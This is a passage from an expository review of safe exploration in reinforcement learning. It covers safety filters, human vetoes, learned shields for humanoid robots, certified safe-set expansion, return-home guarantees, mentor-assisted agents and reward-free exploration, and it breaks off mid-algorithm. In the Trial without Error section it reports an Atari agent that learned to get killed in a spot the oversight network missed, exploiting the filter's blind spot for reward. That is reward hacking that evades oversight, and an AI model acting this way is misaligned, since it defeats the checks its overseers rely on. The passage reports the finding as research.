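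The count of zero excludes the random episodes, which ended whenever the ball or spaceship crossed a boundary. On a real machine, Dalal and colleagues expect a cautious backup controller to take over at that point. The layer also predicts only one step ahead, so it needs a margin. In the ball tasks, it started correcting actions when the ball was a tenth of the box's width from the wall, but a heavier or faster machine might need more room to stop. The simple formula assumes that only one limit matters at a time, which might not hold in a narrow gap, where moving away from one wall means moving towards another.

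The filter also needs training data with good coverage. When Dalal and colleagues collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the network's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. They concluded that varied data matter more than low prediction error.

### A person with a veto

A person can help block unsafe actions because some dangers are easier to recognise than to define. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched an agent learn Atari games at reduced speed and blocked disastrous actions before they took effect. The system replaced each blocked action with a safe one and penalised the agent. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained to imitate the person's decisions took over the blocking, and the game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

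Nothing in an Atari game is a real disaster, so the researchers chose some events to count as catastrophes: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight, there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the rate in Road Runner fell from one death in 200 frames to one in 10,000.

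Road Runner was harder partly because the agent gained by dying. Dying at the right moment let it replay part of the first level, where points were easier to get than on the second. An early version of the network blocked the usual way of doing this. But after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it, which the network did not classify as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. An agent that keeps trying new things while earning reward for harm is in effect searching for the filter's mistakes. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the network, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

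Saunders and colleagues estimate the cost in human time as

$$C=t\times\rho\times N$$

where t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for every catastrophic one, and N is the number of catastrophic examples that the network needs. For Pong, this gives 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. But once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the agent had been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, they estimate at least a year. They also considered only catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment.

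*UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that systems in which people correct a robot as it learns still generally rely on an operator to monitor the robot, decide when to step in and supply the correction. Its method assigns these tasks to a second learned agent, which trains alongside the policy, and keeps human takeover as a fallback.

### Guardian

*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates exploration from safety by splitting the agent into two parts. A learner explores and seeks reward with no safety term in its objective, and a guardian replaces each action the learner proposes with the nearest one in a safe set. The designer must supply a test of which actions are safe in each state. The agent learns from both recorded games and its own play.

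The Atari-100k benchmark allows only 100,000 steps of play in each of its 26 games. Guardian's mean score on it was 3.02, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1. RLPD, the method Guardian builds on, scored 2.07, and the best competing method scored 2.69. The median scores were much closer, at 1.25 for Guardian and 1.23 for that competing method.

A high score is weak evidence of safety, however, because in many Atari games staying alive also earns points. A more direct test put trained agents into dangerous situations in Seaquest and measured how long they lasted before breaking a safety rule. The median was 9,634 steps with Guardian and 4,156 with the next best filter. The guardian is supposed to let only safe actions through, but violations still happened, which suggests that the safe set did not account for every violation the test counted. Cai and colleagues also report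 two very different scores for their method on Seaquest, 7,245 and 3,062, so small differences in score between methods may not mean much.

### Filters for humanoid robots

A humanoid robot can be in a safe position and still be about to fall on someone. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2026) therefore trains a network to predict the worst harm that will follow an action if the robot then does all it can to avoid harm. A second network, the filter, learns to change each proposed action as little as possible while keeping the predicted harm within bounds. If no safe action exists, the filter shifts the proposed action towards the least harmful one. Neither network needs a model of the robot's dynamics.

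FAITH was tested on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The robot had to keep every part of its body out of zones that represent people. The table compares FAITH with a filter that uses a simplified model of the robot's movement, at a strict and a looser setting. In the second task, the robot is pushed at the start of each run.

| Filter | Safe runs, walking | Return, walking | Safe runs, pushed | Return, pushed |
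|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123.2 |
| Simplified model, strict | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 115.5 |
| Simplified model, looser | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117.1 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80.0 |

When the robot was walking, FAITH kept 97% of the unfiltered return, and the robot entered a forbidden zone in only about 2 of 4,096 runs. The looser version of the simpler filter earned almost the same return with about 12 violations, so FAITH's advantage is small. When pushed, the robot sometimes gave up its balance and fell away from the zone, which explains the lower return. A physical G1 also did this in a demonstration with boxes in place of a person, but Zhang and colleagues collected no safety statistics on hardware. They state that the learned filter has no formal guarantee because of approximation errors.

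FAITH's networks also learn from unsafe experience, which the algorithm stores and reuses throughout training. Gathering this experience causes no damage in a simulator, but FAITH would not have protected a real robot while its filter was still learning.

### What the policy learns behind a filter

A filter changes the data the policy learns from. In the example above, the policy proposed an action of 1 and the safety layer replaced it with 0.4. If the algorithm records the result under 1, the policy learns that proposing 1 is harmless, which is true only while the filter is running. If it records the result under 0.4, the data describe the environment correctly but contain nothing about 1. The policy may then overestimate the value of 1 and keep proposing it.

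Guardian records the action that the agent carried out and ignores unsafe actions when it estimates the value of future states. Without this correction to the value estimates, the agent's score on Qbert fell from 17,464 to 13,478, slightly below the 13,867 it earned with no guardian. Saunders and colleagues instead penalise the policy for proposing a blocked action. A shield can avoid the problem by giving the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses, so that the agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer actions.

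Penalizing the agent for blocked actions does not make the filter unnecessary. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after learning. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues found that their agent still attempted a catastrophic action about 12 times per thousand episodes after it had mastered the game. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice, which suggests that continued learning was making the agent forget the danger.

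Some researchers nevertheless want a policy that can work without its filter, because a humanoid has limited computing power and noisy sensors. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) trains such a policy with a filter based on a *control barrier function*, a number h that is zero at the edge of the safe region and positive inside it. The filter requires h to keep at least a fixed fraction of its value at each step. If h is the distance to an edge and the fraction is 0.9, a robot 2 metres away may move no closer than 1.8 metres on the next step, so it has to slow down as it approaches. During training in simulation, the filter corrects unsafe actions, and the policy earns more reward when it needs less correction. After training, a G1 humanoid avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter.

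In this case, the filter mainly helps the policy learn safe behavior, and its safety guarantee holds only during training. *HULK* (2026), which removes a similar filter from a humanoid after training, states that the unfiltered policy does not inherit the guarantee.

If the filter will stay on, the policy should train with it. On Car-Circle, a driving task, FAITH earned a return of 19.20 when its policy trained through the filter and 8.96 when it didn't. A policy that has not adapted to the filter keeps proposing moves that the filter changes, and the smallest correction at each step may be a poor choice for the whole task. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (2026) points out that earlier work does not address how to adapt a trained humanoid controller to a filter already in use.

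### How over-cautious filters reduce coverage

Zhang and colleagues draw on an earlier theorem that the best policy trained through a perfect filter earns as much reward as the best policy that is always safe. A perfect filter changes every action that would take the robot into a state where harm is unavoidable, and no other actions. A filter can also improve exploration, as in the spaceship tasks, where it prevented crashes that would have ended the episode. With Guardian, the agent visited more states than with the other safety methods tested, and nearly as many as with no filter.

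In practice, filters misclassify some actions, and designers usually prefer blocking a safe action to allowing a dangerous one. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a threshold so low that the network blocks many harmless actions, then raising it until the agent can learn the task.

Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, measured the drawbacks of such caution. They first trained a safety policy to return a system to a stable state, using a simulation where failures did no harm. A second policy then learned to reach goals, and the safety policy took control whenever it predicted that recovery would take too many steps. One test used a cart that had to balance a pole while moving to different positions on a track.

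With a threshold of 30 steps for switching in both directions, the cart made no mistakes in any run but covered the track very poorly. Raising the threshold to 70 improved coverage but led to many more mistakes. The best compromise was to hand control to the safety policy at 70 steps and take it back at 30. The cart then reached about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for an agent with no filter, and made at most 27 mistakes in a run of 500,000 steps. The researchers attribute the missed goals partly to the safety policy keeping the cart away from positions near the ends of the track. In a second test, with a simulated drone, coverage was almost as good as without a filter, and no run had more than 7 mistakes.

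The number of mistakes depended heavily on the quality of the safety policy. One safety policy for the cart allowed no mistakes in three runs, while another allowed more than 25 in its worst run. The safety policy also stepped in so often that it produced most of the early data. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues therefore used the lowest of several value estimates, so that the second policy would not overrate actions it had rarely tried.

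A filter can also slow a robot's escape from danger. ATACOM, a safety layer, shrinks any movement at right angles to a nearby boundary, even one away from it. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, changed it to shrink only movements towards the boundary. Across 15 runs per task, agents with this change learned faster in simulated robot-arm air hockey and drone flight, with similar or fewer violations except early in training. The original layer needs equations for the robot's motion and its limits. In a version that learns the limits from data, the change helped in one form of a simplified air hockey task but made no clear difference in another.

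A filter can reduce coverage by much more than its error rate, because one wrongly blocked move can close off every state beyond it. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks one safe move in twenty, always in the same places, and the only way to the east wing is a corridor twenty moves long. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole corridor is open is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. In the other 64% of cases, the robot never reaches the east wing. If the filter is fixed, the robot can't discover the mistake, because it never tries the blocked move.

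## Exploring outward from a region known to be safe

A robot can discover that a blocked move is safe if it can use measurements from inside the permitted region to infer something about places just outside. It can then enlarge the region as it learns, and enter each new place only once the data show that the place is safe.

### Certifying a place before visiting it

Suppose the robot can measure a safety margin, a number that must stay at zero or above. Where it stands, it measures 1.0 with an error of at most 0.1, so the true margin is at least 0.9. If the margin can fall by at most 0.5 per metre, it can't drop below zero within 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 metres, so the robot can treat every point within that distance as safe before visiting it.

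Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, write the rule for a general limit h. It admits a state s if some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies

$$l(s') - L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert \;\ge\; h$$

Here l(s′) is the lowest margin at s′ consistent with the data, and L is the fastest rate at which the margin can change with distance, called its *Lipschitz constant*.

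If the robot now drives 1.5 metres and measures 0.7 ± 0.1, the worst case is 0.6, which certifies another 1.2 metres. The steps get shorter as the margin shrinks, and a measurement of 0.1 certifies nothing new. The robot therefore stops a little short of the true edge, by a distance that depends on its measurement error.

The rule needs a margin that changes gradually, such as the distance to the edge measured by a range sensor. A signal that stays at 0 until the robot falls and then jumps to 1 gives no warning, however often the robot reads it.

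### A way back

A state can be harmless in itself but unsafe to enter because the agent can't get back out. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of a skier who avoids a slope leading into a valley with no lift. Most exploration algorithms with guarantees, like some of the coverage methods described earlier, assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. This assumption rules out such valleys, but it does not hold when the agent can do something irreversible, such as crash a helicopter.

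Moldovan and Abbeel therefore define safety as being able to get home. Imagine that someone recalls the robot at a random time T. An exploration policy is δ-safe if there is a homeward policy π_h such that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{reach home from } S_T \text{ using } \pi_h)\big]\;\ge\;\delta$$

where S_T is the state in which the recall finds the robot. The average covers all the environments that the robot considers possible, weighted by its beliefs, and all the runs that could occur in each.

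The same policy for returning home has to work in all those environments. Suppose a courtyard has two exits, one leading home and the other into a pit, and the robot doesn't know which is which. A way home certainly exists, but no policy gets the robot there more than half the time.

Planning with the average environment is also unsafe. Suppose a door locks behind the robot in one possible world and stays unlocked in another, with equal probability. In the average world, each push on the door works half the time, so a robot that keeps pushing always gets out eventually. In reality, the door is either locked or unlocked on every push, so the robot has a 50% chance of staying trapped however often it pushes.

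Moldovan and Abbeel prove that checking the exact condition is NP-hard by turning 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into a maze. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause needs at least one of three conditions to hold. In the maze, each clause is a stage with three parallel rooms, one for each condition, and the robot can leave a room only if that room's condition holds. The robot considers every assignment equally likely, so it has some chance of getting home if and only if at least one assignment satisfies every clause. A fast test for safety would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

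One method imposes a stricter safety requirement. It plans with the average environment but subtracts a penalty wherever the robot is unsure what an action will do. The resulting estimate provably never overstates the chance of getting home. If a door is unlocked with probability 0.8, the penalty is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 per push, and the estimated chance x of getting out satisfies x = 0.8 − 0.32 + 0.2x. This gives x = 0.6, while the true chance is 0.8, so the method estimates the risk of being trapped at 0.4, twice the true risk.

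The robot first solves an ordinary Markov decision process to find the homeward policy with the highest penalised chance of success from each state. It then solves a constrained Markov decision process to maximise an exploration bonus while keeping the penalised chance at δ or above. After every move, it updates its beliefs and repeats both steps.

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method on a simulated rover, using height data for a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater and be unable to get out. The table shows how much the entropy of the rover's height map fell over 15,000 steps, which measures how much it learned about the terrain.

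| Required chance of getting home (δ) | Information gained |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Safety therefore improved coverage here, although the least strict of the three safe settings covered far more ground than the other two. A requirement of 0.98 computed from the average environment, without the penalty, did as badly as no requirement. With the penalty, planning at 0.98 took about 6 seconds per step, compared with 1.6 for ordinary exploration.

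### Gaussian processes, and where expansion stops

To apply the admission rule, a robot needs the range of margins consistent with its data. Much of this research computes this range with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a value at every point, with an uncertainty that is small near the data and grows further away. In 2015, Sui and colleagues used such ranges in SafeOpt, an algorithm that tests only the settings of a system that it has certified as safe. SafeOpt can switch directly to any certified setting, but a robot has to pass through the states in between. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause extended the idea to Markov decision processes in 2016 by admitting a state only if the robot can reach it through safe states and leave it again.

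Standard Gaussian processes slow down as data accumulate because their computation grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues replace them with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which stays equally quick to update as measurements accumulate. Their algorithm keeps a pessimistic set of states that are safe even in the worst case, which the robot never leaves, and an optimistic set of states that might be safe. The robot goes to the state on the border between the two sets whose safety margin is most uncertain, measures there, and updates both sets. Once the uncertainty is low enough, it starts pursuing reward.

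They also tested the method on Martian terrain, using a grid of 40 by 40 cells and a slope limit of 29 degrees. Exploration took 0.79 seconds of computing time and never broke the limit, while an older Gaussian-process method took 10.73 seconds and broke it once. Their table lists 1,979 certified safe states for the new method and 674 for the old one. But the grid has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 can't be a count of distinct safe cells, and the claim that the new method finds nearly three times as many is hard to accept. The new method also needs more steps to expand its safe set.

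Murali and colleagues assume that the robot knows where each move will take it and is unsure only about the terrain. Yang and colleagues study the case where the effects of actions are uncertain. Their model lists the possible next states for every state and action. The robot takes only actions that are safe whichever of those next states occurs, and uses the data it collects to shorten the lists elsewhere. With shorter lists, more actions qualify as safe, and the robot repeats the process until neither the model nor the safe region changes.

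They prove that the region can grow only if data from inside it rule out some possible next states outside it. This requires the environment to have some continuity, so that similar actions in similar states have similar results. The size of the final region can depend sharply on how much continuity the designer assumes. The table shows results for a simple simulated task, controlling the position and speed of a point, where the true Lipschitz constant is 1.73.

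| Assumed Lipschitz constant | Share of the largest possible safe region explored |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

A 16% overestimate was enough to stop exploration almost at once. Exploration also depended sharply on the size of the starting region. When the robot knew the dynamics exactly within a radius of 1 around the resting point, it explored 0.44% of the region, but with a radius of 2 it explored all of it. On a pendulum task, the method stopped at about 52% coverage even with the default settings. Yang and colleagues don't know whether the rest was impossible to explore safely or whether their approximate method for shortening the lists missed something.

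Underestimating the constant is worse than overestimating it, because it removes the safety guarantee. One suggestion is to start with an estimate that is too high and lower it until exploration begins, without going below the true value. This is hard to follow when the true value is unknown, although data from the real system can help estimate it.

### ActSafe

Listing safe states works better for grids than for robots with continuous positions and speeds. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm, ActSafe, that assesses the safety of whole policies instead. The algorithm starts with at least one policy known to be safe. Each episode of exploration then has four steps.

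1. Fit a model to all the data so far, giving a predicted next state and an uncertainty for every state and action.
2. Treat every model within that uncertainty as plausible.
3. Keep only the policies whose expected cost stays within the limit under every plausible model.
4. Among these, run the policy that should pass through the states and actions where the model is most uncertain.

After a fixed number of episodes, the algorithm switches to maximising reward within the same safety condition.

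Step 4 is needed because an agent that only pursues reward may never collect the data that would enlarge its safe set. Suppose a fast route crosses a polished floor, and a delivery robot can't certify the route as safe until it knows how far it would slide on that floor. A dead end has a small patch of the same floor where sliding would do no harm. The dead end offers no reward, so a robot that only pursues reward stays away and never learns that the fast route is safe.

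Yarden As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. Because the limit applies to expected cost, a single run can still exceed it. They also prove that after finitely many episodes the agent finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can reach by safe expansion. The proof assumes smooth dynamics that a Gaussian process can represent, and random disturbances of a known kind.

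In simulations of a pendulum and of a cart balancing a pole, ActSafe incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. A version that relied on the model's average prediction and an algorithm that explored without regard to safety both incurred safety costs. ActSafe's final reward was somewhat lower than theirs.

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with a group of neural networks and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. A newly initialised network cannot predict danger, so they first collected data for 200,000 steps without enforcing safety, which was less than 5% of the data. Afterwards, ActSafe had far fewer violations on Safety Gym than the methods they compared it with, and slightly lower returns than the best of them. In three harder tasks, where the agent got no reward until it reached its goal, it clearly outperformed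 a version that sought only reward and broke the limit once.

### Policy priors and sampled models

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) object that ActSafe's first phase ignores the task, so the agent can perform arbitrarily poorly during that phase. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a *baseline policy* that is known in advance to be safe but isn't necessarily good at the task. This policy might come from a simulator or recorded data.

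Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent takes the action and then hands over to the baseline policy. If the sum is below the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the baseline policy takes over. For example, if the limit is 25, the cost so far is 10, and there is no discounting, the agent can take an action with an estimated further cost of 12, because the total is 22. An action with an estimate of 16 would bring the total to 26, so the baseline policy would take over.

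This resembles a safety filter, but the estimate becomes less pessimistic as data accumulate, so the baseline policy takes over less often. The agent trains inside its learned model, where a run ends as soon as the baseline policy would take over. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the baseline policy would go on to earn, so it learns to avoid a takeover only when it can earn more itself. A bonus for uncertainty encourages it to explore without a separate exploration phase.

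Wendl and colleagues prove that the limit holds with high probability in every episode. They also bound the *regret*, the reward lost over all episodes compared with the best safe policy, and show that the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. The proofs assume, among other things, that the dynamics are smooth. They also need the strong assumption that, from every state, the baseline policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy.

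Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, taking the baseline policy from a simulator whose dynamics differed from those of the test environment. SOOPER stayed within the limit throughout learning in all five and matched or exceeded the return of every other method that did so. They then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. In five training runs, the average reward rose to about twice the baseline policy's, and the car met its safety constraint throughout.

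Finding the worst plausible model is hard in practice, and both ActSafe and SOOPER approximate it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws a finite number of models at random and requires the policy to be safe in all of them, with a small extra margin. With enough samples, at least one is probably very close to the true model.

The number of random models needed can be very large. If each model has probability p of being close enough, it takes log 0.05 ÷ log(1 − p) models to have a 95% chance that at least one is close. For p = 0.1, that is 29. But a model has to be close in every dimension of the state. With five independent dimensions and a probability of 0.1 for each, p is 0.00001 and about 300,000 models are needed. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be large and report that far fewer models were enough in practice, but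 the proof doesn't cover those smaller numbers.

One method also treats exploration as a constraint. The agent maximises reward, but the model's total uncertainty along each episode must reach a set minimum. If the most rewarding policy already meets this minimum, the constraint changes nothing. When no safe policy can meet it, the agent has little left to learn within its safe set, and exploration ends. Using a constraint avoids the need to tune the size of an exploration bonus. On the pendulum task, the method converged faster than versions of ActSafe that explored for the first three or five episodes.

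On the pendulum and cart tasks, the method stayed within its limit in every episode and came close to the best possible return, while a version that checked only the average model broke the limit on both. On a real, toy-sized race car, the method started with a policy learned from recorded drives, improved its reward, and remained safe in three training runs. These results are encouraging for learning on real machines, but a few runs of one small car can't show that the failure rate is low enough for a machine that works near people.

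None of these methods can reach a safe region that an unsafe one separates from the starting region. Vignola and colleagues prove that the final policy is nearly optimal, but only compared with safe policies connected to the starting ones by a continuous path of safe policies. If a faster way of driving is safe but every intermediate speed causes a skid, the car never finds it. Both 2026 methods also learn in episodes, so someone has to return the car to the start after each run.

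### Ten levers

Some dangers have no gradual margin between safe and unsafe actions. Suppose a control room has ten untried levers, one of which destroys the robot, and pulling one reveals nothing about the others. The admission rule never certifies a lever as safe, however much data the robot collects elsewhere. If the robot tries k levers at random, its chance of being destroyed is k in ten. If one of the harmless levers gives a large reward, and the robot keeps pulling levers at random until it finds either that one or the fatal one, it has an even chance of being destroyed.

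*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) illustrates the problem with two possible worlds and two actions. In one world, action A earns a reward of 1 each time, while action B leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, A and B are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in cannot safely find out. Whatever rule it follows, its expected loss grows in proportion to time in at least one of the worlds.

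Much of the theory assumes that no such traps exist or that the environment resets after each episode. Another approach measures regret from wherever the agent has ended up, so falling into a trap adds little to it. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to do well by that measure across sufficiently general classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Why an agent that must learn everything comes to harm

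*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a general result of this kind. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected future reward approaches the most it could still get from its present position. An agent at the bottom of the stairwell can meet this condition, since no policy would do better from there. The environment may have infinitely many states and never reset, and its rules may change over time.

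The theorem also assumes that the true environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. Under these two conditions, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is inaccessible if, from some point on, the agent has no recognisable opportunity to cause it with more than negligible probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or becomes "incapacitated", their term for losing the ability to destroy itself.

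The agent has to allow for a world in which some neglected action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Its present rewards are lower than that, so if it permanently stopped testing that action, it would fail to be optimal in that world. It therefore has to keep testing everything. If a certain test carries a 1% risk of destruction each time, the chance of surviving 500 of them is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, and it keeps falling toward zero as the testing continues.

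Such agents exist in theory. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that Inq, an agent that explores more when it expects to learn more, meets the definition if it plans over a bounded horizon. Cohen and colleagues add that their conclusion applies to all existing asymptotically optimal agents, even without the No Heaven assumption.

The theorem is of limited concern for practical systems because it gives no timescale and applies only to agents that can't rule out any computable environment. It doesn't apply to ActSafe, which assumes smooth dynamics and aims for a good policy only within the region it can safely reach. Incapacitation may also be harmless, since a permanent railing around the stairwell would incapacitate the delivery robot only by preventing it from falling down the stairs. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with more capable agents,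 which would lose much of their ability if they lost every means of destroying themselves. But the theorem does show that no exploration strategy, however clever, can learn to act optimally in every environment and stay safe without outside knowledge.

### Asking for help

A person who knows which actions are safe can guide exploration. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. The mentor is more likely to take over when the expected information gain from exploring is higher. They prove that, in the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and its probability of deferring approaches zero. This guarantee is weaker than optimality because the mentor may be mediocre. In a small test environment with traps and a weak mentor, however, Mentee did better than both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents.

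Kosoy guarantees nearly optimal behaviour under stricter conditions. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, each with finitely many states and actions. The advisor must never take an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run, and must take an optimal action with at least some small probability. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for it for a while. Before each action, the agent checks whether any hypothesis still on its list implies that the advisor would never take that action. If so, the agent lets the advisor act instead and watches.

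In the ten-lever example, the agent doesn't know at first that any lever is harmless, so it asks the advisor. Whichever lever the advisor pulls can't be the fatal one, and the agent may use it from then on. If the advisor picks the best lever at least one time in ten, the agent needs at most ten requests on average to see it. Asking every time would not be good enough, because the advisor might choose among the harmless levers at random.

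Kosoy's bounds depend on how far ahead the agent looks, roughly 1/α steps, where α = 1 − γ. Regret grows at most in proportion to α^(−3/4), and the number of requests grows at most in proportion to α^(−1/4). If the agent looks 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on regret grows 1,000 times and the bound on requests grows 10 times, so both bounds shrink relative to the number of steps it looks ahead. A small risk remains because the agent drops hypotheses that become very improbable, and one of them could be true.

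Both bounds also grow roughly as the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5, so the guarantee is useful only when there are few hypotheses. If each of 20 doors in a building might be a trap, there are 2²⁰ hypotheses, about a million, and this factor alone is about a billion.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) remove the restriction to finitely many states by letting the agent apply what it learns from the mentor in one state to similar states. This applies the same continuity idea to advice instead of measurements. Under standard assumptions from online learning, they prove that regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of time steps. The agent therefore asks less and less often, even though some mistakes are permanent and the environment never resets. They suggest that this may be the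 first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient under such conditions.

Answering occasional questions is much less work than watching every frame, as the overseers of the Atari agents did. But the agent has to recognise when it needs to ask, and the person has to know the answer. Kosoy's proof requires an advisor who never enters a trap, so it doesn't cover an operator who pulls the wrong lever one time in a thousand, or a room whose levers nobody has tried.

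## Maximising coverage within safety limits

An agent that widens its safe region or asks a mentor for help usually explores to learn one task. If nobody has chosen the task yet, the agent has to learn about everything a later task might involve, so it needs to cover as much of the state space as it can. Researchers have studied how much data this takes, and how much more it takes when the agent must also stay within a safety limit.

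### Exploring before the task is known

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) splits learning into two phases. In the exploration phase, the agent records its states and actions over a number of episodes but receives no reward. In the planning phase, it receives a reward function and must compute a policy from its records, with no further access to the environment. The policy's return must be within ε of the best possible for every reward function, including one designed after studying the agent's data. The practical motive is that designers often adjust a reward by trial and error, and an ordinary algorithm might have to collect new data after each change.

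Their method first learns to reach each state at each step of the episode. To do this, it sets a temporary reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to learn a policy that collects it. It keeps the resulting policies and gathers data by running one of them, chosen at random, in each episode. It then estimates the transition probabilities from these data, and a standard planner can use the estimates to find a policy for any reward.

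The method gives no guarantee for states that are almost out of reach, like the cupboard that is nearly always locked. These are states that every policy reaches with probability below δ = ε/(2SH²), where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps in an episode. If rewards are at most 1 per step, ignoring such a state at one step loses at most δ × H in expected reward, so ignoring all of them across the S × H combinations of state and step loses at most ε/2. The method visits every other state-action pair at least 1/(2SAH) times as often as any policy could, where A is the number of actions. This ratio of visit frequencies is a worst-case version of the ratio behind L1-coverage.

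For small ε, the number of episodes grows in proportion to S²A/ε², multiplied by a power of H. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this except in the power of H. If the agent knows its reward from the start, it needs a number of episodes proportional to SA/ε². An agent that doesn't know its reward therefore needs S times as many episodes, or about 1,000 times as many in a building with 1,000 places. Hazan and colleagues' maximum-entropy method can also provide enough coverage, but Jin and colleagues calculate that the number of episodes it needs would grow with the fifth power of S.

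An example shows where the factor comes from. Suppose a lift takes a robot to one of 100 floors, all equally likely, and the robot records 2,500 rides. If a task rewards reaching any of 50 floors chosen beforehand, the robot's estimate of its chance of success is typically off by about one percentage point. If someone instead picks the floors after seeing which ones came up more often than expected, the estimate is off by about eight points, and reducing that error to one point takes about 160,000 rides. An agent that knows its reward needs accurate estimates only for floors chosen beforehand, while reward-free exploration needs them even for floors chosen after seeing the records.

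Exploring without a reward takes few additional episodes in a *linear* Markov decision process, except possibly when episodes are long. In this model, each state-action pair is described by d known numbers, called features, and the probabilities of the next states are a linear function of them. Places with similar features behave similarly, so the agent can learn about one from another without visiting both. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm for reward-free exploration that needs about d²H⁵/ε² episodes. It also proves that an agent that knows its reward needs at least about d²H²/ε² in the worst case. The two bounds differ only in the power of H. Neither depends on the number of states, so with 20 features d² is 400 even if the building has infinitely many places.

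This is consistent with the earlier result. One can write any problem with finitely many states as a linear one with d = SA, but the linear bound then grows with S²A², which is worse than both tabular bounds. Not knowing the reward doesn't worsen the linear bound because, in the hardest linear problems, the agent has to explore every direction of the feature space even if it knows the reward. The advantage of the linear model is that the number of samples needed depends on the number of features instead of the number of states, provided that the designer knows suitable features.

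### SWEET

Jin and colleagues let the agent try any action, with no safety limit. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) adds a limit to the exploration phase by requiring the expected cost of every episode to be at most τ. The total cost of an episode is always between 0 and 1, and the agent is given the cost of every state-action pair. It is also given a baseline policy known to keep the expected cost below τ by some margin.

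The SWEET algorithm builds a model of the environment from its data. For any policy π, the model gives an estimated cost Ĉ(π) and an uncertainty U(π), which is an upper limit on the estimate's error. Each round has four steps.

1. Run the current policy, which at first is the baseline policy, perhaps with a few random actions added.
2. Update the model and the uncertainties.
3. List the admissible policies. If Ĉ + U for the baseline policy is not below τ − a − m, only the baseline policy is admissible. Otherwise, a policy is admissible if

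$$\hat C(\pi)+U(\pi)\;\le\;\tau-a$$

4. Choose the admissible policy with the highest uncertainty as the next current policy. If the baseline has passed its test and this highest uncertainty is below a set threshold, stop exploring.

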